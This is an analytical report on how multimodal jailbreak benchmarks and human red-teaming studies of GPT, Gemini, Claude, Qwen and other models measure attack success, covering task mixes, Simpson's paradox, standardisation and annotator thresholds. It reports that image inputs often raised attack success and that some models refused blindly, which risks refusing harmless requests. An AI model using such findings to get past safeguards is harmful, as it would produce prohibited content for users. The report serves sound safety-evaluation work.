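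When Peng and colleagues rescored Gemini's results with the larger judge, the share that was unsafe in context rose from 19.1% to 43.2% for text-to-image generation, but only from 45.4% to 49.8% for editing. This cut the difference between the two tasks from 26 points to 7. Lee and colleagues, who used the same goals for both tasks, found a difference of 8 points for Gemini-2.5 and 3 for GPT-5. Editing is probably somewhat riskier than generating an image from text, but by much less than the table suggests.

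### Why the two benchmarks disagree about text

On plain text, Peng and colleagues found that 1.0% of Gemini's answers were unsafe, whereas Lee and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 36.4%. Differences in judging explain little of this gap, because Peng and colleagues' figure stayed below 2% with the larger judge, and Lee and colleagues' was still 22.6% with their most lenient judge. The teams used different Gemini models for text, which may have contributed.

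The wording of the requests seems the most likely reason. AdvBench dates from 2023 and its prompts are openly harmful, so providers have had plenty of time to train their models to refuse them. Lee and colleagues instead wrote requests that look ordinary. It may be debatable whether answering some of them breaks any rule, which would also help explain why their judges' rates for this task ranged from 22.6% to 52.3%.

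Both teams tested the same Google model on image tasks, and their results there are much closer. Lee and colleagues reported rates of 44.0% for text to image and 51.6% for editing, while Peng and colleagues reported unsafe rates of 33.1% and 47.6%. The gap between plain text and text to image is 8 points in one benchmark and 32 in the other, mostly because the teams chose their text prompts differently. Both results support the claim that Gemini 2.5 was easier to exploit through images, but neither gives a figure that would apply to other prompts.

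### Refusal or inability

The open models that Lee and colleagues tested never refused a request, yet their average attack success rate on tasks that involved combining images was 27.6%, compared with 39.2% for the two commercial products. The researchers suspect that the open models often failed to understand the instructions and produced arbitrary output, which was usually harmless.

An upgrade can remove the protection that comes from a model's limited ability. Show-o's 0.0% attack success rate on one task probably reflected such limits. Its successor, Show-o2, had a 54.1% attack success rate on text to text, up from Show-o's 15.5%. Show-o2 is built on a different language model, so better understanding may be only part of the reason for the increase.

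Lee and colleagues devised a self-awareness score to separate safety from inability. Each model labels its own outputs as safe or unsafe, and the score is the share of labels that match an outside judge's. Most of the leading models scored around 60%. GPT-5 had the lowest risk of all the models but also a low self-awareness score.

This score probably doesn't show whether a model recognises harmful requests. Suppose a model misunderstands 90 of 100 harmful requests and gives harmless answers, produces prohibited content for the other ten, and labels all 100 outputs safe. Its labels match the judge's 90 times, so it scores 90% without recognising any of the harmful requests.

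A more direct method is to give misunderstanding its own category. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, sorted responses into refusal, misunderstanding, partial compliance and full compliance. They ran each test in a text version and a picture version, and the model answered in text both times. Two of their tests gave these results for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5:

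| Test and version | Refused | Misunderstood | Partly complied | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A, text | 37.9% | 37.1% | 2.8% | 22.2% |
| Test A, picture | 25.8% | 67.8% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Test B, text | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Test B, picture | 45.8% | 37.2% | 3.5% | 13.5% |

The model refused less often with pictures in both tests. Judged by compliance alone, it still looked safer with pictures in test A, because misunderstandings rose by more than refusals fell. In test B, it complied more often with pictures. Azulay and colleagues warn that such attacks may work better as models improve at interpreting pictures, because limited visual reasoning may be stopping them now.

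The study's three judges disagreed on how to categorize 15.7% of responses, most often about whether the model had misunderstood or complied. Because every answer was text, the results don't show how often image generation fails for the same reason.

Weak models can get low harm scores because they refuse requests, rather than because they are unable to answer them. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests related to US crime, includes a check on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. Gemma-2B refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of requests, depending on the type of attack. When an attack succeeded, the model's answers were about as specific as those of larger models, so refusals were the main reason for its low harm scores.

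A model can refuse a harmful request without recognising the harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), an October benchmark of assistants that respond to spoken requests, measures refusal and understanding separately. Gemini 3 Flash often answered requests it understood to be harmful, while Muse Spark, a model from Meta, often refused harmful requests without understanding why they were harmful. Such refusals still lower the attack success rate, but a model that can't tell what is wrong with a request is also likely to refuse harmless ones that resemble it.

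## Arithmetic: how an unequal mix of tasks can reverse a ranking

GPT-5 had a lower attack success rate than Gemini-2.5 on all seven tasks in UniSAFE, the benchmark with matched goals. A tester who reproduced those rates on every task could still report a higher overall rate for GPT-5 by sending the two systems different proportions of each task.

### A worked reversal

A system's overall rate is a weighted sum. For each task, multiply its share of the requests by the attack success rate on it, then add up the results:

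overall rate = *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *s* is a task's share, which the tester chooses, and *r* is the system's jailbreak rate on that task. The shares add up to 1.

Take two of the UniSAFE tasks, combining images and image to text. Lee and colleagues measured the task rates in this table, while the mixes are hypothetical:

| | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on combining images | 34.8% | 43.5% |
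| Rate on image to text | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Overall, if GPT-5 gets 90% combining images and Gemini-2.5 gets 10% | 31.9% | 28.2% |
| Overall, if both get equal shares | 20.2% | 35.0% |

With the unequal mixes, GPT-5's overall rate is 0.9 × 34.8 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 31.9%, and Gemini-2.5's is 0.1 × 43.5 + 0.9 × 26.5 = 28.2%. GPT-5 looks 3.7 points worse, although it did better on both tasks, because most of its requests came from the task where both systems are weaker.

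Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A pattern that holds in every subgroup can disappear or reverse when the subgroups are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The share of patients who died was higher in Italy than in China, yet within every age group it was higher in China. Italy's patients were older on average, and older patients were more likely to die.

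If the tester gives Gemini-2.5 only image-to-text requests, its overall rate is 26.5%. GPT-5's overall rate passes that figure once requests to combine images make up about 72% of its total, since (26.5 − 5.5) / (34.8 − 5.5) = 0.717.

The effect of the task mix is also limited, because a system's overall rate always lies between its lowest and highest task rates. Across all seven tasks, GPT-5's rates run from 5.5% to 34.8% and Gemini-2.5's from 26.5% to 53.9%. Unequal mixes can reverse the ranking only because these ranges overlap, and they can put GPT-5's overall rate at most 34.8 − 26.5 = 8.3 points above Gemini-2.5's. If a study found GPT-5's overall rate 20 points higher, something other than the mix of these tasks would have to account for most of the gap.

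Full reversals may be uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which they occurred in at most 3% of randomly generated tables. But testers don't choose tasks at random, and an unequal mix can distort the gap between two models without reversing their ranking. If image-combining tasks made up 60% of GPT-5's requests and 40% of Gemini-2.5's, GPT-5 would still look safer, but its lead would shrink from 14.9 points to 10.2.

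### Splitting the gap into rates and mix

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to measure the effect of the mix in 1955, which Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, set out alongside related methods. It divides the gap between two overall rates into a part due to the task rates and a part due to the mix:

gap = Σ (difference in rates × average share) + Σ (difference in shares × average rate)

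The symbol Σ means "add up over all the tasks", and each average is taken over the two systems. For the unequal mixes above, subtracting Gemini-2.5's figures from GPT-5's gives:

| Task | Part due to task rates | Part due to mix |
|---|---|---|
| Combining images | −8.7 × 0.5 = −4.35 | +0.8 × 39.15 = +31.32 |
| Image to text | −21.0 × 0.5 = −10.50 | −0.8 × 16.0 = −12.80 |
| *Total* | *−14.85* | *+18.52* |

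GPT-5's better performance on the tasks lowers its overall jailbreak rate by 14.9 points relative to Gemini-2.5's, but its harder task mix raises it by 18.5. The two effects add up to the observed gap of 3.67 points.

The part due to task rates equals the gap that would remain if both models had the average of their two task mixes, as *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) notes for death rates. Here the average of 90/10 and 10/90 is an equal split, and the equal-shares row of the first table shows that gap, 14.9 points.

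Using the average mix is a convention. The split is −9.9 and +13.6 with GPT-5's mix as the common one, and −19.8 and +23.4 with Gemini-2.5's. GPT-5 comes out ahead with either mix because it does better on both tasks. If each system did better on one task, the choice of mix could determine which seemed to have the better task rates.

### Giving every system the same mix

The usual remedy is direct standardisation, which keeps each system's measured rate on each task but applies the same task shares to every system. The method comes from the study of mortality. According to Keiding and Clayton, an actuary named Neison apparently worked it out over Christmas 1843 to compare English districts whose populations differed in age.

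*Age Standardization of Death Rates* (Anderson and Rosenberg, 1998) illustrates this kind of reversal with two imaginary groups. Group A has 50 deaths per 1,000 people and group B has 40, although A has the lower death rate at every age. A's overall rate is higher because 60% of its members are 65 or older, compared with 10% of B's. Applying the same age distribution to both groups changes the rates to 42 for A and 52 for B.

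The same problem affects trends. Anderson and Rosenberg report that the US death rate rose by 3.3% between 1979 and 1995 as the population aged, while the age-standardised rate fell by 12.6%. A provider's jailbreak rate could likewise rise from one year to the next because testers added more image editing, even if the system had improved on every task.

When two systems are tested on the same mix of tasks, the one with the lower success rate on every task also has the lower overall rate. This isn't true of some other statistics, such as AUROC, a common score for detectors such as content filters. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad example above a random good one. Pooling tasks means comparing bad examples from one task with good examples from another, so the pooled score isn't an average of the task scores. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When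 Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, compared 35 methods for spotting a language model's errors. In 66 comparisons, one method scored higher than another on all four tasks but lower on some mix of them, even though the mix was the same for both methods.

### Choosing the weights

Someone still has to choose the common mix, and Anderson and Rosenberg say no "correct" standard exists. Equal weights are the simplest option, but the share each kind of work receives then depends on how a benchmark divides it into tasks. UniSAFE has four image-output tasks and three text-output tasks, so equal weights give image output 57% of the total weight. Splitting image editing into two tasks would raise that share even if the products stayed the same.

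Weights based on real use are closer to what ordinary customers do. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* introduced what the company called the largest study of consumer use to date. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reported that multimedia tasks made up 7% of messages. That category may not match image output exactly. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT’s most popular features* (2025) reported that users upload images more often than they create them. Many of those uploads probably lead to a text answer. Ordinary use is also a poor guide to what people seeking prohibited content ask for.

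Usage weights have to be the same for every system. If testers weight each product's results by what its own customers do, the task mixes differ again and the ranking can reverse. Those rates could still help a regulator estimate how much prohibited content each product generates, but they wouldn't show which product better resists the same requests.

A third possibility is to give more weight to tasks whose prohibited output does more damage. The total is then an index of harm rather than the share of attacks that succeed, and the weights depend on someone's judgement of how bad each kind of output is.

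Two reasonable sets of weights can produce opposite rankings. The table below applies three sets to the UniSAFE rates for GPT-5, Gemini-2.5 and the open model OmniGen2. The second row uses the 7% multimedia figure as a rough share for image output. The third is based on equal numbers of image-output and text-output requests and the assumption that a prohibited picture is three times as harmful as a prohibited text. Within each group, every task counts equally.

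| Weights | Weight on image output | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5 | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks equally | 57% | 20.8% | 41.7% | 36.6% |
| Rough consumer use | 7% | 9.7% | 34.0% | 37.2% |
| Assumed severity | 75% | 24.8% | 44.4% | 36.3% |

Gemini-2.5 looks safer than OmniGen2 under the usage weights and less safe under the other two sets of weights. The order changes when image output reaches about 26% of the total. OmniGen2's advantage comes mainly from two tasks, image combination and multi-turn editing, where its attack success rates were 26.1% and 17.4%. Open models may fail on these tasks because they misunderstand them, so OmniGen2's advantage may reflect its limited ability.

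GPT-5 has the lowest rate in every row. Its rate is lower than Gemini-2.5's on all seven tasks, so no common set of weights can reverse their order. GPT-5's rate still varies from 9.7% to 24.8%, so standardised rates from studies that used different weights shouldn't be compared.

Official statistics have the same problem. When the United States replaced its 1940 standard population with one for 2000, the ratio of black to white death rates fell from 1.6 to 1.4, according to the US health agency CDC. For one type of heart disease among men, the ratio fell from 1.07 to 0.96, which reversed the order (Sorlie, Thom and colleagues, 1999, *Age-Adjusted Death Rates*). The newer standard gave more weight to older people, though neither standard was wrong.

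Researchers can reduce disputes by choosing the weights before they see the results and publishing the rate for each task so that readers can apply their own weights. Movahhedrad and colleagues similarly warn that, with mixes, picking a convenient range after seeing the results changes the claim. When each system leads on some tasks, the task rates are more informative than any single total.

### When the test was uneven or the task rates are missing

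Standardising after an uneven test costs precision. Suppose a tester sends Gemini-2.5 100 requests to combine images and 900 image-to-text requests, then gives the tasks equal weight. Those 100 requests now determine half the result. The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is

√ Σ *w*²*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*

where *w* is the weight of a task, *r* the rate on it and *n* the number of requests. That comes to 2.6 points, compared with 1.5 if the tester had sent 500 requests of each kind. It is better to equalise the mix before testing than to correct it afterwards.

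Some reports give only an overall rate and the number of requests for each task. A reader who has another system's task rates can use indirect standardisation, calculating the overall rate that the other system would have had on the same mix. On GPT-5's 90/10 mix, Gemini-2.5's task rates would give 41.8%. GPT-5's actual rate of 31.9% is 0.76 times that, so a reader can see GPT-5's lead without knowing its task rates.

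The ratio still depends on the mix. If combining images made up only 10% of the requests, the same calculation would give 8.4% against 28.2%, a ratio of 0.30, even though neither system had changed. So ratios from different mixes can't be used to rank several systems. The statistician G. Udny Yule recognised this weakness in 1934 and, as quoted by Keiding and Clayton, called the indirect approach "hardly a method of standardisation at all".

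### How mixes become unequal

Testers sometimes choose different tasks for different products. They may add image editing for a product known for it, or reuse an older set of text prompts for a product they have tested before.

Products also offer different functions. Lee and colleagues left a dash in their results wherever a model didn't support a task, and they could test Show-o on only four of the seven tasks. On those four, Show-o's average jailbreak rate is 20.4%, about 60% higher than GPT-5's 12.7%. But GPT-5 averages 20.8% on all seven tasks, so the two models look equally safe if only their overall averages are compared.

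A task that a model can't perform has no jailbreak rate, so it should be left blank rather than scored as zero. Entering zeros for Show-o's three missing tasks would cut its average to 11.6% and make it look much safer than GPT-5. A product without image editing can't make a prohibited edit, which matters when estimating the total harm it could do, but this isn't a result of its safeguards. The simplest solution is to compare systems only on the tasks they share. If a seven-task average is essential, a reader can fill the gaps with 0% and then with 100% to find the lowest and highest possible averages, which for Show-o are 11.6% and 54.5%.

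The mix can also change after the tester has sent the requests. A chat model may refuse to make a picture and reply in words. If the tester sorts results by output type, that refusal counts as a safe text answer instead of a failed attack on image generation. A filter may return an error or nothing, and a tester who treats this as a technical fault may drop the request from the results.

Suppose a system receives 100 image requests and 100 text requests. Of the image requests, 30 produce prohibited pictures, 30 produce harmless ones and 40 meet a refusal. Ten of the text requests produce prohibited text. The tester's treatment of the 40 refusals changes the results:

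| Treatment of the 40 refusals | Image rate | Text rate | Overall rate | Rate with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failed image attacks | 30% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Move them to the text results | 50% | 7% | 20% | 29% |
| Drop them as errors | 50% | 10% | 25% | 30% |

Only the first row measures how the system handled the requests. In the other two rows, standardisation increases the distortion because it gives half the weight to an image rate that excludes every refusal. This would put a system that refuses often at a greater disadvantage than one that rarely does.

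If half the image requests instead time out at random, the image rate stays at 30%, but images become a third of the results and the overall rate falls from 20% to 16.7%. Reweighting the results to the planned shares corrects this error, but not the one caused by removing refusals, which changes the image rate itself. Testers therefore need to sort requests by the task requested and record filter blocks separately from faults such as time-outs.

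### Differences within a task

Standardising by task can still mislead if the requests within a task differ. Keiding and Clayton describe a case from 1882, when the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard studied the deaths of 341 doctors. Adjusting for age alone, he expected 301 deaths at national rates, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But most of the doctors had worked in Copenhagen or provincial towns, where death rates were higher. When he also used separate rates for each type of district, he expected 392 deaths, and the doctors looked healthier than their neighbours.

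Harm categories could play the same role as the Danish districts. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini-2.5 and OmniGen2 were relatively good at avoiding sexual and disturbing content, but more vulnerable to requests for certain violent images and for illicit or dangerous content. If one provider's image-editing test consisted mostly of violent requests and another's mostly of sexual ones, weighting image editing equally for both would not make their rates comparable. Differences in prompt wording would cause the same problem.

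Westergaard's advice was to keep dividing the data until further divisions no longer changed the result. With jailbreak tests, the numbers soon become too small for that. Dividing 700 requests among seven tasks and seven harm categories leaves about 14 in each cell, so one extra success changes a cell's rate by about seven percentage points. Sending every system the same requests makes these divisions unnecessary, because the mix is then the same for each system however the requests are divided.

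If one model leads another on every task, as GPT-5 leads Gemini-2.5, the task mix can't explain the lead. The lead could come from filters as well as from safety training, and standardising the tasks can't separate their effects.

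## Human red teaming: the same prompts sent to every provider

The simplest way to give every system the same task mix is to send them all the same prompts. Appen, a data company, did this in two phases and had people rather than an automated judge rate how harmful each answer was. Van Doren and Ford reported the first phase in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (September 2025). Appen published results for both phases in February 2026, after testing a newer model from each of the same four providers. Those providers have since released newer models. Appen has a commercial interest in the subject, since its *Frontier Alignment* page advertises red teaming to AI developers.

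### One set of prompts, eight models

Twenty-six experienced red teamers wrote 363 scenarios involving illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. They wrote each scenario in two versions, one with text only and one with text plus an image, for a total of 726 prompts. Both versions used the same general type of attack. Appen sent every prompt to all four models in each phase and kept one answer from each. Annotators then rated the answers from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful") without knowing which model had produced them or whether the prompt had included an image.

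These are the attack success rates Appen published in February 2026:

| Model | Phase | Overall | Text plus image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1 | 19% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2 | 27% | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 9% | 5% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2 | 19% | 19% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B (Mistral) | 1 | 62% | 61% | 63% |
| Pixtral Large (Mistral) | 2 | 55% | 50% | 60% |
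| Qwen VL Plus (Alibaba) | 1 | 39% | 47% | 31% |
| Qwen Omni (Alibaba) | 2 | 34% | 35% | 33% |

The two phases produced 82,256 ratings, but they all concern the same 363 scenarios. Adding annotators makes the score for each answer steadier without making the scenarios more representative. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) analysed the phase 2 models in *Same Model, Different Weakness* and found that the choice of scenario explained more of the variation than the choice of model.

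Images appeared only in the study's prompts, and every response was text, so the results don't measure how easily users can get these providers' products to generate or edit a prohibited picture.

### Text alone or text with an image

Appen chose to split the prompts evenly between text and text plus image, and the gaps between providers depend on that split. In phase 1, GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus were about two points apart on text and at least 37 points apart on text plus image. The two models would have seemed about equally vulnerable in a text-only study, but attacks on Qwen VL Plus would have succeeded about five times as often as attacks on GPT-4o if every prompt had included an image.

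The four phase 1 models rank in the same order for both input types, and only the gaps between their rates change. Across all eight models, the order changes too. GPT-4o has the second-lowest rate on text plus image but the fourth-lowest on text alone, behind GPT-5 and both Claude models.

Refusals probably explain much of GPT-4o's pattern. Annotators flagged "default refusals", generic answers that only decline. Appen estimated GPT-4o's chance of giving one at 83% when the prompt included an image and 40% when it didn't. Qwen VL Plus was less likely to give a default refusal with an image (9%) than without one (23%). Appen reached the models through their APIs, so it couldn't tell whether these refusals came from the model or from a filter.

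Other researchers have found that images make attacks easier. Derner and Batistič report in *Beyond Words* that turning a prompt's text into an image raised attack success rates and lowered refusal rates. For *MSTS*, Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 prompts whose harmful meaning appears only when the model combines the text with the image, along with a text-only equivalent of each. MiniCPM-2.6, a small open model, gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the prompts with images and 2.5% of the text-only ones.

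These results may be compatible with Appen's, because "text plus image" covers several kinds of prompt. In 211 of Appen's 363 pairs, the image is harmless and the harmful part is in the text, so a model could refuse based on the text alone. In the other 152, the harmful part is in the image, as it was for Derner and Batistič. A set with more prompts of that kind might have led to more successful attacks. But Van Doren and Ford found no significant difference between the ways of combining text and image, so this explanation is only a possibility.

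The language of the prompts is also part of the task mix. Ford and colleagues repeated phase 2 in Mexican Spanish, with human translators and nine Spanish-speaking annotators. Pixtral Large had a much higher attack success rate than Qwen Omni in English (50.5% against 31.2%) but a slightly lower one in Spanish (32.0% against 35.6%). GPT-5's rate fell to 11.2% in Spanish, level with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Different people rated the two languages, so differences between annotators could explain some of the change.

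### What the rate counts

Van Doren and Ford describe the attack success rate as the share of responses rated harmful, but their figures match the share of *ratings* above "not at all harmful". For GPT-5, 12 annotators gave 8,712 ratings to 726 answers, and 2,318 (26.6%) were above the lowest level. That figure could result from all 12 annotators objecting to about 27% of the answers, or from about three of them objecting to every answer. If a successful attack required a majority of annotators to see harm, the rate would be about 27% in the first case and zero in the second.

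The low threshold is a bigger problem. A rating of "mildly harmful", which Appen's scale defines as minor and negligible harm, counts as much towards the rate as "extremely harmful". Annotators also disagreed most often over the two lowest levels, and the cut-off falls between them.

Raising the threshold to "moderately harmful" widens the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in phase 1. On text plus image, Van Doren and Ford's published ratings put GPT-4o at 8.4% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 7.0% at the original threshold. At the higher one, the rates are 6.2% and 2.5%, which differ by a factor of 2.5 even though the answers and annotators are the same.

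The same calculation for both input types together gives these shares of ratings:

| Model | Mildly harmful or worse | Moderately harmful or worse | Very harmful or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 26.6% | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.7% | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.1% | 8.2% | 4.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | 62.4% | 53.4% | 37.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 54.9% | 43.4% | 29.2% |
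| Qwen VL Plus | 38.6% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| Qwen Omni | 33.9% | 26.9% | 18.2% |

In each phase, Anthropic has the lowest rate at all three thresholds, followed by OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. The order is therefore much more trustworthy than any single rate.

Section 4.1, which describes phase 1, gives different February figures from the tables, which are the better source to quote. The section puts GPT-4o at 6.7% on text plus image (9% in the table of rates) and 4.3% on text (30%), Pixtral 12B at 72% on text plus image (61%), and Claude Sonnet 3.5 below 3% on both input types (5% and 12%). Several of the section's figures match Van Doren and Ford's estimates of each model's chance of failing across both input types, adjusted for differences between prompts and annotators. They were probably copied from those estimates by mistake.

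The table of rates also has a smaller error. It lists Claude Sonnet 3.5's overall rate as 9%, but the rate calculated from the ratings is 10.7%, which is also the figure Ford and colleagues use.

### Refusals as a route to low harm scores

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) had already reported that the models hardest to attack tended to avoid harm by giving evasive answers. Van Doren and Ford treat refusal as a legitimate safety outcome, but recommend reporting it separately from how harmful the other answers are.

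Appen's ratings make that possible:

| Model | Default refusals, share of all ratings | Mildly harmful or worse, share of the remaining ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 19.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.1% | 63.7% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1% | 56.1% |
| Qwen Omni | 40.0% | 56.5% |

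GPT-4o's overall rate was half that of Qwen VL Plus, mostly because GPT-4o refused more often. Excluding default refusals, the two are only about four points apart. The last column isn't a safety ranking, because each model refused different prompts and the ones it answered may have been harder or easier to handle well.

Appen's own counts don't support its February conclusion that the Claude models were safest because of their high refusal rates. GPT-4o had the most default refusals in phase 1 and Qwen Omni had the most in phase 2, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave hardly any. Claude may still have declined many requests with an explanation or a suggested alternative. Annotators would presumably have rated such answers "not at all harmful" without flagging them, so the data can't show how many there were.

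The lowest rating also covers harmless misunderstandings, which Röttger and colleagues call "safe by accident". Qwen-2-VL, another Alibaba model, gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of their prompts but was safe only by accident on 53%.

### Did GPT and Claude models become easier to jailbreak?

Appen claimed in February that attack success rates had risen by 8 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5 and by 10 points between the two Claude models. There are several reasons to doubt that the newer models had become less safe, even though the prompts were identical.

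OpenAI's rate rose only if answers rated "mildly harmful" are counted, because their share grew from 4.0% to 13.9%. The share rated at least moderately harmful fell from 15.2% to 12.7%, and the share rated very or extremely harmful fell from 9.4% to 5.5%. Claude's rate rose at all three thresholds, though by only 2.5 points at the middle one.

OpenAI had changed its safety training in a way that would produce this pattern. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its rules allow instead of simply refusing. The training reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so a bare refusal gets little reward and a serious violation gets none. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3, an earlier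 model trained to refuse. OpenAI evaluated its own models in this comparison and didn't include GPT-4o.

Yuan and colleagues also describe a change in OpenAI's rules, which now let the model give general information on some subjects it previously had to refuse. Because Appen's annotators judged harm, they could well have rated a permitted answer "mildly harmful", which would raise GPT-5's attack success rate without any jailbreak.

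Appen also changed annotators between phases, using 17 in phase 1 and 12 in phase 2. Its analysis of refusals counts 29 participants, the sum of the two, so apparently nobody rated both generations of models. A stricter second panel would make every newer model look worse.

Ford and colleagues' results show how much the panel matters. They used only nine of the 12 English-speaking annotators, chosen to match the Spanish-speaking panel in age and gender:

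| Model | Phase 1 predecessor | Phase 2, nine annotators | Phase 2, all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.1% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 11.3% | 19.1% |
| Pixtral Large | 62.4% | 50.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen Omni | 38.6% | 31.2% | 33.9% |

With nine annotators, OpenAI's increase disappears and Anthropic's shrinks to less than a percentage point. Ford and colleagues now say that rates fell in three of the four model families, which is true of their English results. But the fall they report for OpenAI, from 19.2% to 14.7%, is too large because the second figure includes the Spanish answers. In English, the rate fell by about one percentage point, and a different panel of annotators could easily produce a difference of that size.

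If these are the same ratings that Appen used in February, the other three annotators must have rated about 52% of GPT-5's answers, 43% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 42% of Qwen Omni's above "not at all harmful". They would therefore have rated Qwen Omni roughly as safe as Claude and safer than GPT-5, whereas the other nine rated it much less safe than either. One possible reason is that Qwen Omni often refused without adding anything, which left strict annotators nothing to object to.

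This also weakens an argument that Ford and colleagues make about Spanish. They say a difference in leniency between the panels couldn't have reversed the order of Qwen Omni and Pixtral Large, because it would have moved every model in the same direction. But the three omitted annotators were stricter about some models than others, and uneven strictness can change a ranking even when the models' answers stay the same.

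Appen's statistical model was meant to account for differences between annotators, but the fitting procedure did not fully converge (it stopped before settling on the best estimates), and Appen presents the results with that warning. Even with a well-fitted model, it would be hard to separate a change in the tested models from a change in the panel when no annotator rated both generations.

The way the prompts were written could have biased the comparison in the other direction. The red teamers revised prompts after a refusal. If they were testing them on the phase 1 models, the final set was suited to those models' weaknesses and should have worked less well on the newer models. A rise would then be more worrying than it looks, and the falls for Mistral and Alibaba would be less impressive. The ranking of providers could also be affected if the red teamers tested revisions on some companies'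 models more than others.

The evidence doesn't show that GPT or Claude models became easier to jailbreak overall. It better supports a shift in OpenAI's weaknesses from text prompts to prompts that combine text and images. Even with the more lenient group of nine annotators, the rate on text plus image rose from 8.4% for GPT-4o to 18.6% for GPT-5, while the rate on text fell from 30.1% to 17.7%. Claude's rates changed less but in the same directions, rising from 7.0% to 10.9% on text plus image and falling from 14.3% to 11.6% on text. Appen could test this fairly cheaply by asking the phase 2 annotators to rate a few hundred of its saved phase 1 answers.

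## Multi-benchmark reports: what an overall safety score averages

Appen wrote its own prompts and sent them to every model. Other teams run several models on existing benchmarks and average the results. Ma, Wang and colleagues did this with seven models from five providers in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2...* (January 2026). Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai led the work. OpenAI, Google and xAI have since released newer models.

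### Which models took which tests

The team tested three modes. In the language mode, both the request and the answer are text. In the vision-plus-language mode, the user adds one or more images, but the answer is still text. In image generation, the user describes a picture and the model makes it.

| Provider | Tested on language and on vision plus language | Tested on image generation |
|---|---|---|
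| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | None |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Nano Banana Pro |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-VL | None |
| ByteDance | Doubao 1.8 | Seedream 4.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | None |

The abstract describes each model as assessed in all three modes, but no model took all three sets of tests.

The language average covers five benchmarks. ALERT, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT contain English requests for harmful content, Flames has difficult prompts in Chinese, and BBQ tests for social bias. The vision-plus-language average covers four benchmarks with 4,852 prompts, including harmful memes and image-text pairs that look harmless separately but are harmful together. Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier from Alibaba, judged the answers in both modes, except on BBQ, which has an answer key. Alibaba also provides one of the tested models.

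The team then tested the same five models with jailbreaks. These are the average safe rates:

| Model | Language, benchmarks | Language, jailbreaks | Vision plus language, benchmarks | Vision plus language, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% | 92.1% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% | 82.5% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% | 72.0% | 58.7% |
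| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% | 68.0% | 68.3% |

GPT-5.2 ranked first in every column, but the order of the other models varied. Grok ranked last on both sets of benchmarks but second against the language jailbreaks.

Two further tests did not measure resistance to jailbreaks. In one, the models labelled content in 18 languages as safe or unsafe, which shows how well they recognise harmful text but not whether they would refuse to write it. The other checked their answers against rules drawn from American, European and Singaporean AI frameworks. GPT-5.2 followed these rules 90% of the time, and the other four models did so between 46% and 77% of the time.

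### What happens when only two providers' image generators count

Ma and colleagues didn't calculate an overall score for each provider. The scores in the next table are averages of the benchmark safe rates they reported, with each mode weighted equally even though the benchmarks differ from mode to mode.

| Provider | The two modes all five share | Every mode tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 91.9% | 91.9% |
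| Google | 85.3% | 76.9% |
| Alibaba | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| ByteDance | 77.1% | 67.4% |
| xAI | 67.3% | 67.3% |

OpenAI leads Google by 6.6 points on the shared modes and by 15.0 points over every mode tested. More than half of the larger gap exists only because Google's image generator was given a hard test that OpenAI's wasn't. Google also drops from second place to third, behind Alibaba, when every mode is counted, although Gemini 3 Pro had the higher average on the modes Google and Alibaba share.

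OpenAI would probably have kept its lead. Its three-mode average would have fallen below Google's only if its image generator had scored below about 47%, and Nano Banana Pro scored 60%. But Seedream 4.5 scored 48%, so a score that low is possible.

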